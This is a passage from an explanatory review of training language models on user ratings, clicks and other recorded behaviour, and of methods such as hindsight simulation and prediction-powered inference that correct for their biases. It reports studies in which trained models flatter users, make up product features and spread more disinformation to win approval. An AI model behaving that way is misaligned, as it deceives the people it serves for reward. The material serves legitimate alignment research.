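Raw ratings are only part of what goes into training, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model trained on comparisons. They had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invites a distorting reply, and kept the 360 most likely to elicit one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers checked whether the replies the preference model scored highest were more likely to support a distortion than replies chosen at random.

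Choosing replies by the preference model's score did not change the rate much. The model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not show the clear preference that users' ratings suggested, but it gave little protection either. The researchers also simulated a preference model that always avoided distorting replies when it could, and found that the 32 replies often included a better one.

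The test depends on what counts as a distorting reply, and the paper's examples are debatable. In one, an overwhelmed user with a report due at five o'clock hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to stop and eat something immediately. Another gives nearly the same advice but adds that they know their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The grader, also a language model, labelled the first reply as supporting a distortion and the second as avoiding it. The preference model scored the first reply higher, and many people in the user's situation would also prefer it.

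Sharma and colleagues also found that their grader sometimes classified similar replies differently for no apparent reason. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a standard preference model doesn't reliably discourage this behaviour than of how often such a model rewards real harm.

### Who reacts, and when

Reaction counts reflect the opinions of the users who react. At Meta, 999 in 1,000 chatbot replies got no heart reaction, and the reward model treated them all as negative examples. These must include replies that users hated, replies that solved the problem so fully that the user left the app, and replies to users who didn't know the feature existed.

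Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives blunt career advice to 100,000 people and warm advice to another 100,000. The blunt advice helps 80,000 people, and one in 1,000 of them sends a heart, for a total of 80 hearts. The warm advice helps only 40,000, but it makes them more inclined to respond, and three in 1,000 of them send a heart, for a total of 120. The warm advice scores higher on hearts, though it helped half as many people.

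An A/B test doesn't remove this bias. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike at the start, but a model can still change how readily people react. The 28% increase in hearts at Meta could mean that more people were satisfied, or that about the same number were satisfied but a cheerful farewell reminded more of them to press the heart. Han and colleagues' results can't separate these explanations. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where an affectionate reaction comes naturally.

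Thumbs ratings are a little more informative, because users can mark a response they dislike instead of just leaving it unrated. But users also choose whether to give these ratings. Anthropic warns that those who do may not be typical of its users, and that they probably rate the best and worst conversations more often than ordinary ones. A rating on Claude.ai shares the conversation with the company, which may discourage people from rating their most private conversations, where bad advice could do the most damage.

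The mix of users and conversations can also change. As models improve, users have fewer outright failures to complain about, so a larger share of the ratings comes from other kinds of conversation. Sharma and colleagues mention this as a possible reason that distorting conversations became more common in their data. A developer who sees approval rise from 76% to 84% can't tell from the ratings alone whether the answers improved or the mix of users or conversations changed.

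Timing is a separate problem that would remain even if everyone rated every reply. The customer who wrongly thought they could take back a resignation may be delighted with a chatbot that agrees and give it a thumbs-up within seconds, but they will learn the truth only when they ask for the job back. Few people would then look up the old conversation to change their rating. Sharma and colleagues regard their count of actual harms as a minimum because users who regret following advice may never return to say so.

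### What follow-up messages add

Users also give feedback by carrying on the conversation. If someone gets a chart and then asks for a label on the vertical axis, the chart evidently lacked something they wanted. Users send such messages far more often than they leave heart reactions, and they often explain what was wrong.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied user feedback in two public collections of chatbot conversations. One comes from a site where people try out and compare models, and the other from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their conversations. They went through 109 conversations by hand. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, including corrections, rephrased requests and questions about missing details, and praise was rare.

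Praise was also an unreliable guide to quality. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request because they wanted it to continue. A developer who rewarded every praised reply would also reward compliance with some harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or working from the original question alone, and then trained small models on the rewritten answers. Using the complaints improved scores in three of four comparisons on a test of short questions, but lowered scores in all four on a test of longer and more complex requests. One explanation the researchers offer is that the complex requests were already clear, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes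 made it follow explicit instructions less closely.

The way researchers score answers may explain part of this disappointing result. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues used a reward model to choose between answers written with and without the complaint. The model chose the answer written with the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it was given just the original question. An answer that meets a need the user mentioned later can look worse to a judge who doesn't know about that need.

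In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 real cases in which a user had pointed out a fault in a chatbot's answer, and asked models to revise the answer with or without the user's message. A large model fixed the fault in 89% of cases with the message and 70% without it. A small model fixed it in 53% of cases with the message and 26% without it.

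The researchers then selected the cases in which only the revision based on the user's message had fixed the fault, and asked a strong language model which of the two revisions was better. It picked the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The other verdicts include both ties and wrong choices. Developers who use a language model to check whether user feedback helps could therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

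These figures are approximate because another language model judged whether each fault had been fixed. Its agreement with human checkers, corrected for chance, was 0.81 out of 1 on answers into which the researchers had inserted errors, but only 0.24 on the real conversations. With the inserted errors, the user's message still raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small one's from 43% to 78%, although a language model had written those messages too.

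Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model judge whether each real complaint should apply to all users who ask the same question, and only 47.9% passed. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of these judgements. The remaining complaints were of no use for training a model that serves everyone. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan is expressing a preference that other people asking for pasta may not share. The study tested only whether feedback helps a model revise an answer, and did not train a model with the revisions.

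When results arrive quickly, follow-up messages can overcome the problem of timing. For example, a programmer might run the chatbot's code and paste the error message into the chat, which provides information about the outcome that a heart or an annotator's comparison can't. Slower results are harder to connect to the original advice. The person who resigned on bad advice may also return, but probably in a new conversation about finding another job.

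## Models trained on clicks, purchases and other recorded behaviour

Websites record which headlines people click, what they buy and how long they watch a video. Like ratings from chatbot users, these records come from people acting for their own reasons, but nobody has to choose to give a rating. A developer can train a model to predict such behaviour, or reward a model for writing text that produces more of it.

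### Predicting which headline readers clicked

Between 2013 and 2015, the American news site Upworthy ran thousands of tests in which it randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used these records to measure how well language models predict what readers click.

The models had to pick the headline with the higher click rate from each pair. Both headlines had appeared with the same story and picture, but their click rates were clearly different. In one pair, 1.20% of readers clicked on "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" and 0.27% clicked on "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" Some of the models had been trained on headline tests from before October 2014, and all of them were tested on the same 2,892 pairs from later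 tests.

| Predictor | Winners correctly picked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar pairs with their winners | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked once | 72.1% |
| Simple text classifier trained on the click records | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on the click records | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the click records | 86.5% |

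Qwen3-8B is an open model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Before it was trained on clicks, it did little better than guessing on the headlines. After training, it was right far more often than Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Having Opus reason at length and vote five times on each pair raised its score only from 70.2% to 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs.

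The training uses Suh and colleagues' method for polls, with click rates in place of poll answers. The prompt contains up to eight headlines for one story and the question of which one readers clicked most. If three headlines had click rates of 1%, 2% and 1%, the model should learn to give them probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.

In another version, the model reads one headline at a time and predicts

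click rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + s)))

where s is the model's score for the headline and a is the appeal of the story, which is the same for all its headlines. Suppose two headlines about a puppy get click rates of 3% and 2%, and two about tax get 1% and 0.5%. Without a, the model would learn mainly that puppies are popular. With a, it learns only how much better each headline did than its rival, and the better tax headline has the larger lead (0.70, compared with 0.42). This version picked 87.4% of the winners, but its advantage over the other version could be due to chance.

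### What the headline study compares

Jung and An describe the untrained model's answers as reflecting stated preferences, but they did not survey any readers. Their study compares models' answers with people's clicks, so it can't show whether people would have predicted their own clicks any better than the models did.

The Qwen model in the table had not been trained to follow instructions, so its low score of 53.7% may reflect poor ability at the task and have little to do with preferences of any kind. When the researchers put the same question to a compressed version that had been trained to follow instructions, it picked the same headline in both orders for only 27% of pairs. Most of its answers therefore depended on which headline came first.

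The improvement of 33 percentage points shows that training on thousands of real results helps a model predict more such results, but not that clicks make better training data than labels. To test that, researchers would have to ask a sample of readers about the same headlines, train another copy of the model on their answers, and compare the two copies' predictions.

In the real tests, headlines with a question mark usually lost to those without (the correlation between having a question mark and winning was −0.17). Before training, Qwen3-8B tended to pick the headline with the question mark (a correlation of +0.08), even when asked which headline had the higher click rate. Opus favoured headlines without question marks, but less than half as strongly as readers did. After training on clicks, Qwen3-8B's picks closely matched the real pattern.

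An editor who relied on the untrained model would therefore choose too many question headlines. The result doesn't show that people say they like such headlines but don't click on them, because nobody asked them. It also doesn't prove that deleting a question mark would bring in more readers, because the paired headlines differed in other ways.

### Where training on behaviour helped less

Jung and An ran similar comparisons on other kinds of behaviour. For news clicks, a model had to pick which of up to five articles a particular reader had opened. Without information about the reader, both the trained model and Claude Sonnet did only modestly better than guessing, which would be right about 22% of the time. Adding the last ten headlines the reader had clicked raised each model's score by about nine points. On 3,000 new cases, the trained model was right 38.1% of the time and Sonnet 38.6%,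 effectively a tie. The reader's own click history helped much more than training on other people's clicks.

Watch time was even harder to predict. When given the captions of two short videos, the trained model correctly identified which one a viewer had watched longer 56.2% of the time. Adding the viewer's history raised Sonnet's score from 53.5% to 59.4% but barely changed the trained model's, perhaps because the training didn't teach it to use the history. Captions may also be the wrong evidence, since they leave out most of what keeps someone watching.

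Training worked better for likes. On 200 new short videos, the trained model identified which had many likes per view 68% of the time from the title alone and 78% of the time when a description of some frames was added. Sonnet scored 59% and 58%, respectively. But in an earlier sample, a rule based only on video length was right 68.6% of the time, close to the trained model's 71.8% from titles. The model may therefore have learned more about which kinds of video get likes on that platform than about which titles appeal to viewers.

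### Why a useless phrase can look effective

Upworthy assigned its headlines at random, so a busy news day couldn't favour one headline over its rival. Most companies' records don't come from random assignment, so events like this can skew comparisons.

Suppose a shop sends 300 marketing emails over a year, 100 of them in December, each to the same number of customers. After each December email, 10% of recipients buy something, whatever its wording. In other months, 4% do. The shop puts "Last chance!" in 80 of the December emails but in only 20 of the other 200. Emails with the phrase have an average purchase rate of 8.8%, and emails without it 4.6%. The phrase appears to almost double sales, even though it has no effect.

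December is a confounder because it influences both the wording and the result. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) argues more generally that training on such records produces text that is correlated with good results, while a developer wants text that causes them. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye from heart reactions for a similar reason.

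Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, used answers from a question-and-answer site for academics to demonstrate the problem. Readers give higher scores to answers posted on Mondays than to answers posted on Fridays. Questions also get more views and higher scores early in the week, so the difference probably comes from traffic rather than better writing. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer. The greeting can't have affected the scores, because people voted before it was added.

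A small model first learned to imitate answers from the site. It then learned from pairs of answers to the same question, with the higher-scoring answer marked as preferred. After the imitation stage, 13.7% of its answers contained the word "Happy", about the same as the share of answers posted on Mondays. After training on the pairs, 21.2% of its answers contained the word.

The Monday answer had won only 52% of the pairs in which exactly one answer came from a Monday, an edge small enough to be due to chance. But as with biased labels, optimisation magnifies small differences. A 52% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.08. With this experiment's β of 0.1, the formula for ideal training predicts that the greeting's share would rise from 13.7% to about 26%. The trained model showed more than half the predicted increase.

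Historical records can still be useful. Loghmani took the Upworthy tests and kept just one headline from each, to imitate the records of a site that had never run an experiment. A model trained on these single headlines scored 0.74 at telling winners from losers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on the full comparisons scored 0.82. Some of that gap may come from the amount of data, because the single headlines were only about a quarter of the total.

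The study also shows how confounding can mislead a developer who tests a model on more of the same records. Click rates on Upworthy rose and fell from month to month. When Loghmani chose training settings by checking predictions against other historical click rates, the chosen model followed these monthly swings too closely. Limiting the model's flexibility more made it worse at predicting historical click rates but better at picking winners in the randomised tests, so a developer without those tests would have had no reason to choose that setting.

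### Correcting for a known confounder

Loghmani proposes removing the confounder's effect before training. The method, DeconfoundLM, assumes that a recorded result has the form

result = effect of the text + effect of the confounder + random error

The developer estimates the effect of the confounder, subtracts it from each result and trains on what is left. In the email example, the developer would subtract 6 points from every December purchase rate. All emails would then have a rate of 4%, and the phrase would show no advantage.

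The confounder's effect is difficult to estimate when the confounder is correlated with the wording. For this, Loghmani uses an instrumental variable, a measured factor that changes the confounder, is unrelated to the text, and affects the result only through the confounder.

The main test was a simulation with sports headlines. Loghmani made cheerful headlines perform better, but also made sad news attract a larger audience. The second effect was slightly stronger, so cheerful headlines did a little worse in the raw records. A model rewarded for raw performance wrote headlines with an average cheerfulness of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely above the 0.48 it had started with. It also mentioned popular East Coast teams much more often. With the correction, average cheerfulness rose to 0.85, close to the 0.88 of a model trained on cheerfulness itself with some random error added.

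The simulation was a favourable test, because its results followed the same kind of equation that the method assumes. A real company would have to know its confounders, have records of them and find a suitable instrument. Even then, it may be unclear what to subtract. Upworthy's click rates could have changed between months because the audience changed, or because new editors wrote better headlines. Subtracting the monthly average would remove the editors' contribution too.

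### Advertising clicks as a reward

Meta used recorded behaviour to train a language model, AdLlama, to write advertisements that get more clicks. Facebook advertisers can type in the text of an advertisement and get alternative versions from the model. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training.

The training data came from advertisements for which people had written several versions of the text while keeping the picture, title and intended audience the same. In each pair of versions, the one with the higher click rate counted as preferred. This produced about seven million pairs for training a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF with an extra penalty for length. Thousands of people had seen each text, so a pair reflected far more people's reactions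 than an annotator's label does.

Comparing versions of the same advertisement removes many confounders, including the season and the product, but it may not remove all of them. Meta's delivery system looks for the version that works best while the advertisement runs, so different versions may reach somewhat different people.

The reward model predicted the better version in only about 57% of new pairs, but chance variation in clicks limits how high this figure can be. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and 2,000 people see each one, the better text will have the higher recorded rate only about 64% of the time. A judge that always picked the better text would therefore seem wrong in about 36% of such pairs.

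During training, the language model's scores kept rising, but after a while its text became repetitive or irrelevant. To decide when to stop, Jiang and colleagues used another reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human preference labels. They still needed people to detect the decline in quality, even though clicks had replaced labels as the reward.

Meta then ran a ten-week A/B test in early 2024, randomly giving 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate example advertisements. Click rates were 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with about 3.1%, or two extra clicks per thousand views. The true relative increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 13%.

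Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their text, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8. This suggests that they liked its proposals. But clicks might have risen even if the average text was no better, because Meta's system had more versions to choose from and could find a good one more often.

The experiment shows that a reward based on clicks can increase real clicks. It doesn't show that clicks work better as a reward than annotators' choices would, because the other model had no training on preferences. It also doesn't show that the advertisements served anyone better, and Jiang and colleagues did not report whether people were glad they had clicked. They would have preferred to train on purchases, but purchases were too rare to give a reliable signal.

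### Thorough answers and popular ones

The text that language models write also reflects assumptions about what people respond to. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to about 26,000 questions on Quora, Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and divided them into four levels of popularity. They then had language models write answers intended to reach each level, and compared how real and generated answers changed from one level to the next.

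In answers meant to be more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among real answers, popularity was correlated positively with emotional appeal and memorable wording, and weakly negatively with explicit reasoning. The researchers used the generated answers to fit a rule that predicted intended popularity from style, then applied it to real answers. Its predictions were no better than guesses, and for all four model families they had a slightly negative correlation with real popularity.

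Zhang and colleagues also developed a method that finds and rewrites over-explained passages. It brought the style of the generated answers about 54% closer to that of real ones, and people preferred the rewritten answers to comparable real answers in 67.4% of judgements. This was a preference comparison, though, so the rewritten answers wouldn't necessarily get more votes on Reddit.

Votes are also a confounded measure. Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of the topic's popularity, but an answer posted in the first hour has more time to collect votes than one posted a week later, and a well-known author attracts more readers.

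Developers who replace annotators with a language model as the judge will probably reward thoroughness, while those who train on votes will probably reward feeling and style. Neither suits every question. For example, someone asking how to cope with a bereavement may not want numbered steps, but someone asking whether two medicines are safe together needs the reasoning, even if a funny anecdote would get more votes.

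### Whether people want what they click on

Click records are close to ideal for an editor who wants to predict which headline will get more clicks, but a developer training a general assistant usually wants more than a prediction of behaviour. Jung and An point out that their model predicts clicks, not benefit to readers, and that someone could use it to write clickbait.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan analyse what happens when people make choices they wouldn't endorse. They model a user as having an impulsive side, which decides from moment to moment whether to continue, and a reflective side, which cares about how the time was spent.

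A simplified version with invented numbers shows why more engagement can be a bad sign. Suppose the first video someone watches is worth 5 points to them on reflection, and each further video takes away 1 point because of the lost time. After each video, they impulsively watch another with probability p, so the average session lasts 1/(1 − p) videos. If p is 0.5, they watch two videos on average and gain 4 points. If the site finds more compelling videos and p rises to 0.9, they watch ten on average and lose 4 points. Recorded viewing is five times higher, but the person would have been better off not opening the site.

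If the person realises this on reflection, they may stop visiting altogether, and the site loses the viewing it was meant to gain. But someone who watches ten good documentaries leaves much the same record as someone who can't stop watching, so clicks alone can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly showed that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from errors.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. They collected two sets of posts for each of about 800 users. Twitter's algorithm had chosen one set, largely by predicting what the user would react to, and the other contained the most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then said which posts they wanted to see.

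The algorithm showed users more angry posts, and more posts hostile to their political opponents, than a chronological feed would have. Users said the political posts it chose made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones. Overall, though, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. Predicting engagement seems to have worked reasonably well for users on most subjects but badly on politics.

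The researchers also worked out that if the site ranked posts by users' answers instead, people would see less anger and hostility, but possibly also fewer posts from the other side. Stated preferences have their own weakness, because telling a researcher that you dislike angry posts sounds better than saying you enjoy them.

### Training for an audience's approval

Rewarding a model for winning people over can also encourage it to mislead them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news article, a model wrote two messages. An audience of 20 chose between them, and the model learned to imitate the majority's choice. In one version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

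GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, simulated all 20 audience members using short biographies. GPT-4o checked the messages for deception and other problems. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after the training that included comments.

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
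| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In one case, a trained model called a watch cover silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

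El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's posts. That increase is large, at about 32 extra posts in 1,024, but the 14% rise in Llama's misleading claims amounts to only about three extra sales pitches in 1,024. The gains in approval were also modest. The trained models' messages beat the original models' messages in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons.

The effect also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with basic details such as age, education and income, misleading product claims and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The main comparisons were between the trained models and the same models before this training, so they can't separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of training a model on its own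 writing.

The only test with real people concerned Llama's sales pitches. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, people said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy the product. This suggests that the simulated audience's taste was realistic, but nobody bought anything, and the answers don't show whether the misleading claims persuaded people.

Real customers might punish deception in ways that the simulated ones couldn't. El and Zou note that people can draw on outside knowledge and reject made-up claims. Someone who ordered the watch cover because it was described as silicone could return it. But a developer who rewarded every sale would still count that one as a success, unless the training data included returns.

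## Tests of ways to make labels match real behaviour and outcomes

Developers would like to know whether a chatbot's advice turned out well for users, but the results come late and users seldom report them. Some researchers have therefore changed what annotators see or how they judge. Others use a small number of real outcomes to correct many cheap labels.

### Judging advice after seeing the result

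People who rate advice as soon as they receive it have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences their prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the consequences and showing them to raters before asking for a judgement.

The main test used a simulated online shop. The chatbot was given the price and eight features of three products, and the customer, who needed one of those features, had to ask the chatbot about the products. A purchase without that feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. Two had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the first would score 1 and buying the second 0.77. A third cost $1,010, but its description didn't give the resolution. A chatbot trained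 on immediate judgements claimed it was 8K, and the customer chose it.

The training used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, instead of people. It played the customer, decided what to buy and chose which of two shops' chatbots had served it better. In the hindsight version, it was told whether the product had the required feature before choosing between the chatbots. After training on immediate judgements, one chatbot got an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. With hindsight training, purchases scored 0.18, or 0.12 when the much smaller chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself.

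The researchers then had 200 people each do one shopping task with one of two trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had collected only the first ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the chatbots. Random assignment makes the experiment good evidence that hindsight training improved the replies. But the researchers gave participants their requirements, the chatbots had generated their replies in advance, the task took about five minutes, and participants did not spend their own money on a television.

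The consequences were also unusually easy to simulate, because the simulator only had to check whether a product had a feature. It would have no such list of facts to check for a quarrel between friends. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because a chatbot can't influence a simulator that isn't given the conversation, so misleading the customer earns no reward. But the simulator's own mistakes still affect the labels. If it predicts that every apology will succeed, training will favour advice to apologise, whether or not apologies help real friendships.

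The simulation has to run far enough into the future, too. Suppose each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, and the best and worst possible steps differ by D points. Stopping after N steps can then misstate the difference between two ways of advising by up to

γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, the error could be as large as 3.1 points after ten steps but only 0.05 after fifty. Career advice may need a long simulation, in which small errors in the simulated events can build up.

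Evaluators also need to know about the options that weren't chosen. In another example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but a chatbot trained with hindsight claimed that only the $950 one did. The customer would learn that the racks were adjustable but not that the cheaper machine had them too. In the simulation, giving the evaluator full information about all the products aligned ratings with purchase scores. But outside the simulation, people rarely find out what would have happened if they had followed different advice.

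Liang and colleagues also compared their simulated customer with 30 human participants. It chose the same shop as the majority in all ten scenarios. A judge that matched the majority 80% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in nine attempts.

### Changing how annotators judge

Another approach is to change how annotators turn what they value into a choice. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simple game about driving a van across a grid. Participants learned the scoring, then compared pairs of short paths.

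Suppose each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. After three moves, one path has two coins and a score of −1, but it is six moves from the goal, so its best possible final score is 43. Another has no coins and a score of −3, but it is two moves from the goal, so its best possible final score is 45. Someone who judges by the score so far prefers the first path, while someone who judges by the best possible final score prefers the second. The training algorithm has to be based on one of these rules, and if people judge by a different one, it may produce a wrong estimate of what they value.

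The researchers tried three ways to make people follow the assumed rule. They displayed the relevant number beside each path, taught people the rule, or changed only the question, for instance from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The table shows the share of choices that fitted each rule, first in a comparison group and then in the group whose task they changed.

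| Change to the task | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the number that rates each option had a large effect, but it isn't practical in real labelling because the developer would already have to know how good each option is. Teaching people a rule for choosing also worked, except when they had to apply the harder rule to a new game, which they found tiring. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only for the rule based on the score so far.

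Except in the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people. The significance tests treated these people's hundreds of choices as independent, so they probably overstate how certain the results are.

Labels can fit the assumed rule better without being closer to what people want. Participants who had learned to judge by the score so far rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the other rule. Their choices fitted the algorithm's assumption better than the comparison group's did, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to the choices containing too little information to determine the rewards.

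A developer could even assume that shorter answers are always better, teach annotators to choose the shorter one and get a perfect fit. Consistency checks have the same weakness. In the game, the researchers could compare the learned reward with the true scoring because they had set it themselves. For career advice, a developer might ask annotators "Which answer would leave this person better off in a month?" instead of "Which answer is better?" That is a more suitable goal, but annotators still have to guess what will happen.

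### Correcting many labels with a few outcomes

Suppose annotators judge 10,000 pieces of advice and predict that 70% will help. The developer follows up 200 randomly chosen users and finds that the advice helped 60% of them, although annotators had predicted 72% for those same cases. The annotators were too optimistic by 12 percentage points, so the developer subtracts 0.12 from the overall average:

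0.70 − (0.72 − 0.60) = 0.58

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine many machine predictions with a few accurate measurements. Human labels can take the place of the predictions. *PERRY* (2025) explains that the large set makes the estimate more precise and the small set corrects its bias.

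Another way to write the same sum is 0.60 + (0.70 − 0.72). The 200 outcomes alone give an estimate of 60%. The labels for those 200 cases were slightly more favourable than the rest, so the estimate falls by two points.

How much the labels help depends on how well they track the outcomes. If labels and outcomes disagree in 30 of the 200 cases, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points, compared with 7 for the outcomes alone. If they disagree in 80 cases, the margin grows to about 9 points and the developer would do better to ignore the labels. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing a weight λ from the data:

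estimate = 0.60 + λ × (0.70 − 0.72)

The estimate uses only the outcomes when the weight λ is 0 and is the original correction when λ is 1. A well-chosen λ is essentially never worse than either.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many outcomes to measure, and warns that treating predictions as real outcomes leads researchers to plan studies that are too small. In the example with 30 disagreements, a margin of 3 points would require about 640 measured outcomes with the labels or 1,020 without them. This reduction is useful when each outcome requires an interview, but the developer would still need hundreds of interviews.

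The correction relies on the measured cases being typical. If people the advice helped are twice as likely to answer the follow-up as the others, a true success rate of 60% will appear to be 75%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must not come from a model trained on the same outcomes. Such a model would look more accurate on those cases than it is on others, and the margin of error would be too small.

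Correcting an average also does not improve a reward model, which learns only from differences between answers. Suppose half of the advice is agreeable and half is blunt. Annotators predict that 80% of the agreeable advice and 60% of the blunt advice will help, but the true figures are 46% and 70%. Subtracting 12 points from both predictions corrects the average from 70% to 58%, but agreeable advice still leads by 20 points, so training would still favour it.

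The developer has to estimate the correction separately for each type of advice. The method allows this, because it can also estimate the effect of a particular feature of an answer. But 200 outcomes divided among 20 types leave only ten for each, and the correction will not remove a bias that depends on a feature nobody recorded.

### Fitting stated and real choices together

Transport economists face a similar problem when they forecast demand for a railway line that doesn't exist yet. A survey can describe the new line, but people may overstate how often they would use it. Records of real journeys avoid that bias but can't include the line. Real routes also tend to be either fast and expensive or slow and cheap, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and price. Since about 1990, following work by Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa, economists have fitted a single model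 to both survey answers and journey records.

The chance that someone takes the train instead of driving is

P(train) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ(V(train) − V(car))))

V is the value of each option, calculated from its time, price and other features. The scale factor μ measures how closely choices follow those values. Economists usually set μ to 1 for real journeys and estimate it for the survey.

Suppose the train saves 10 minutes, worth 0.1 each, but costs £3 more, with each pound worth 0.2. The train's net advantage is 0.4, so 60% of real travellers take it. If survey answers are noisier, with a scale factor of 0.5, only 55% of respondents choose it. An economist who left out the scale factor might conclude that respondents care less about both time and money. Including it accounts for the difference, and a minute is worth 50p in both the survey answers and the real choices.

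Preference labels could fit into the same model, because its formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a scale factor. Random errors that shrink a reward gap from 1 to 0.57 would appear as a scale factor of 0.57.

A scale factor can't correct a bias towards one kind of answer, however. If survey respondents give too little weight to price, the model needs a separate price weight for the survey. Similarly, a developer could add a term for the extra credit that annotators give to agreeable answers. To estimate it, the developer would need real choices between agreeable and corrective answers. As with transportability, they would also need an assumption that the data can't supply, in this case that annotators and users give the same weight to some other features, such as clarity.

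The joint model also treats real choices as the standard. That suits a railway company forecasting ticket sales, but if users choose flattering advice when they are upset, a model fitted to those choices will learn to flatter them.

### Predicting late results from early ones

Some results take months to appear. Susan Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index to estimate them sooner. Researchers use older data that contain both early measures and the late result to learn how to predict the late result from the early measures. In a new experiment, they record only the early measures, predict each person's late result, and compare the average predictions between groups.

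Suppose that 80% of users who were satisfied after a week had solved their problem three months later, compared with 40% of the others. A new chatbot raises satisfaction after a week from 50% to 60%. The index predicts that the share of solved problems will rise from 60% to 64%.

The index is valid only if the new chatbot affects the late result entirely through the early measures, a condition called surrogacy. If the chatbot raised satisfaction by flattering people, it might have solved no more problems than before, or even fewer if it discouraged people from apologising, but the index would still predict an increase. Adding early measures, such as whether the person has contacted their friend, may capture more of these effects. The link between early and late results must also be the same in the old and new data.

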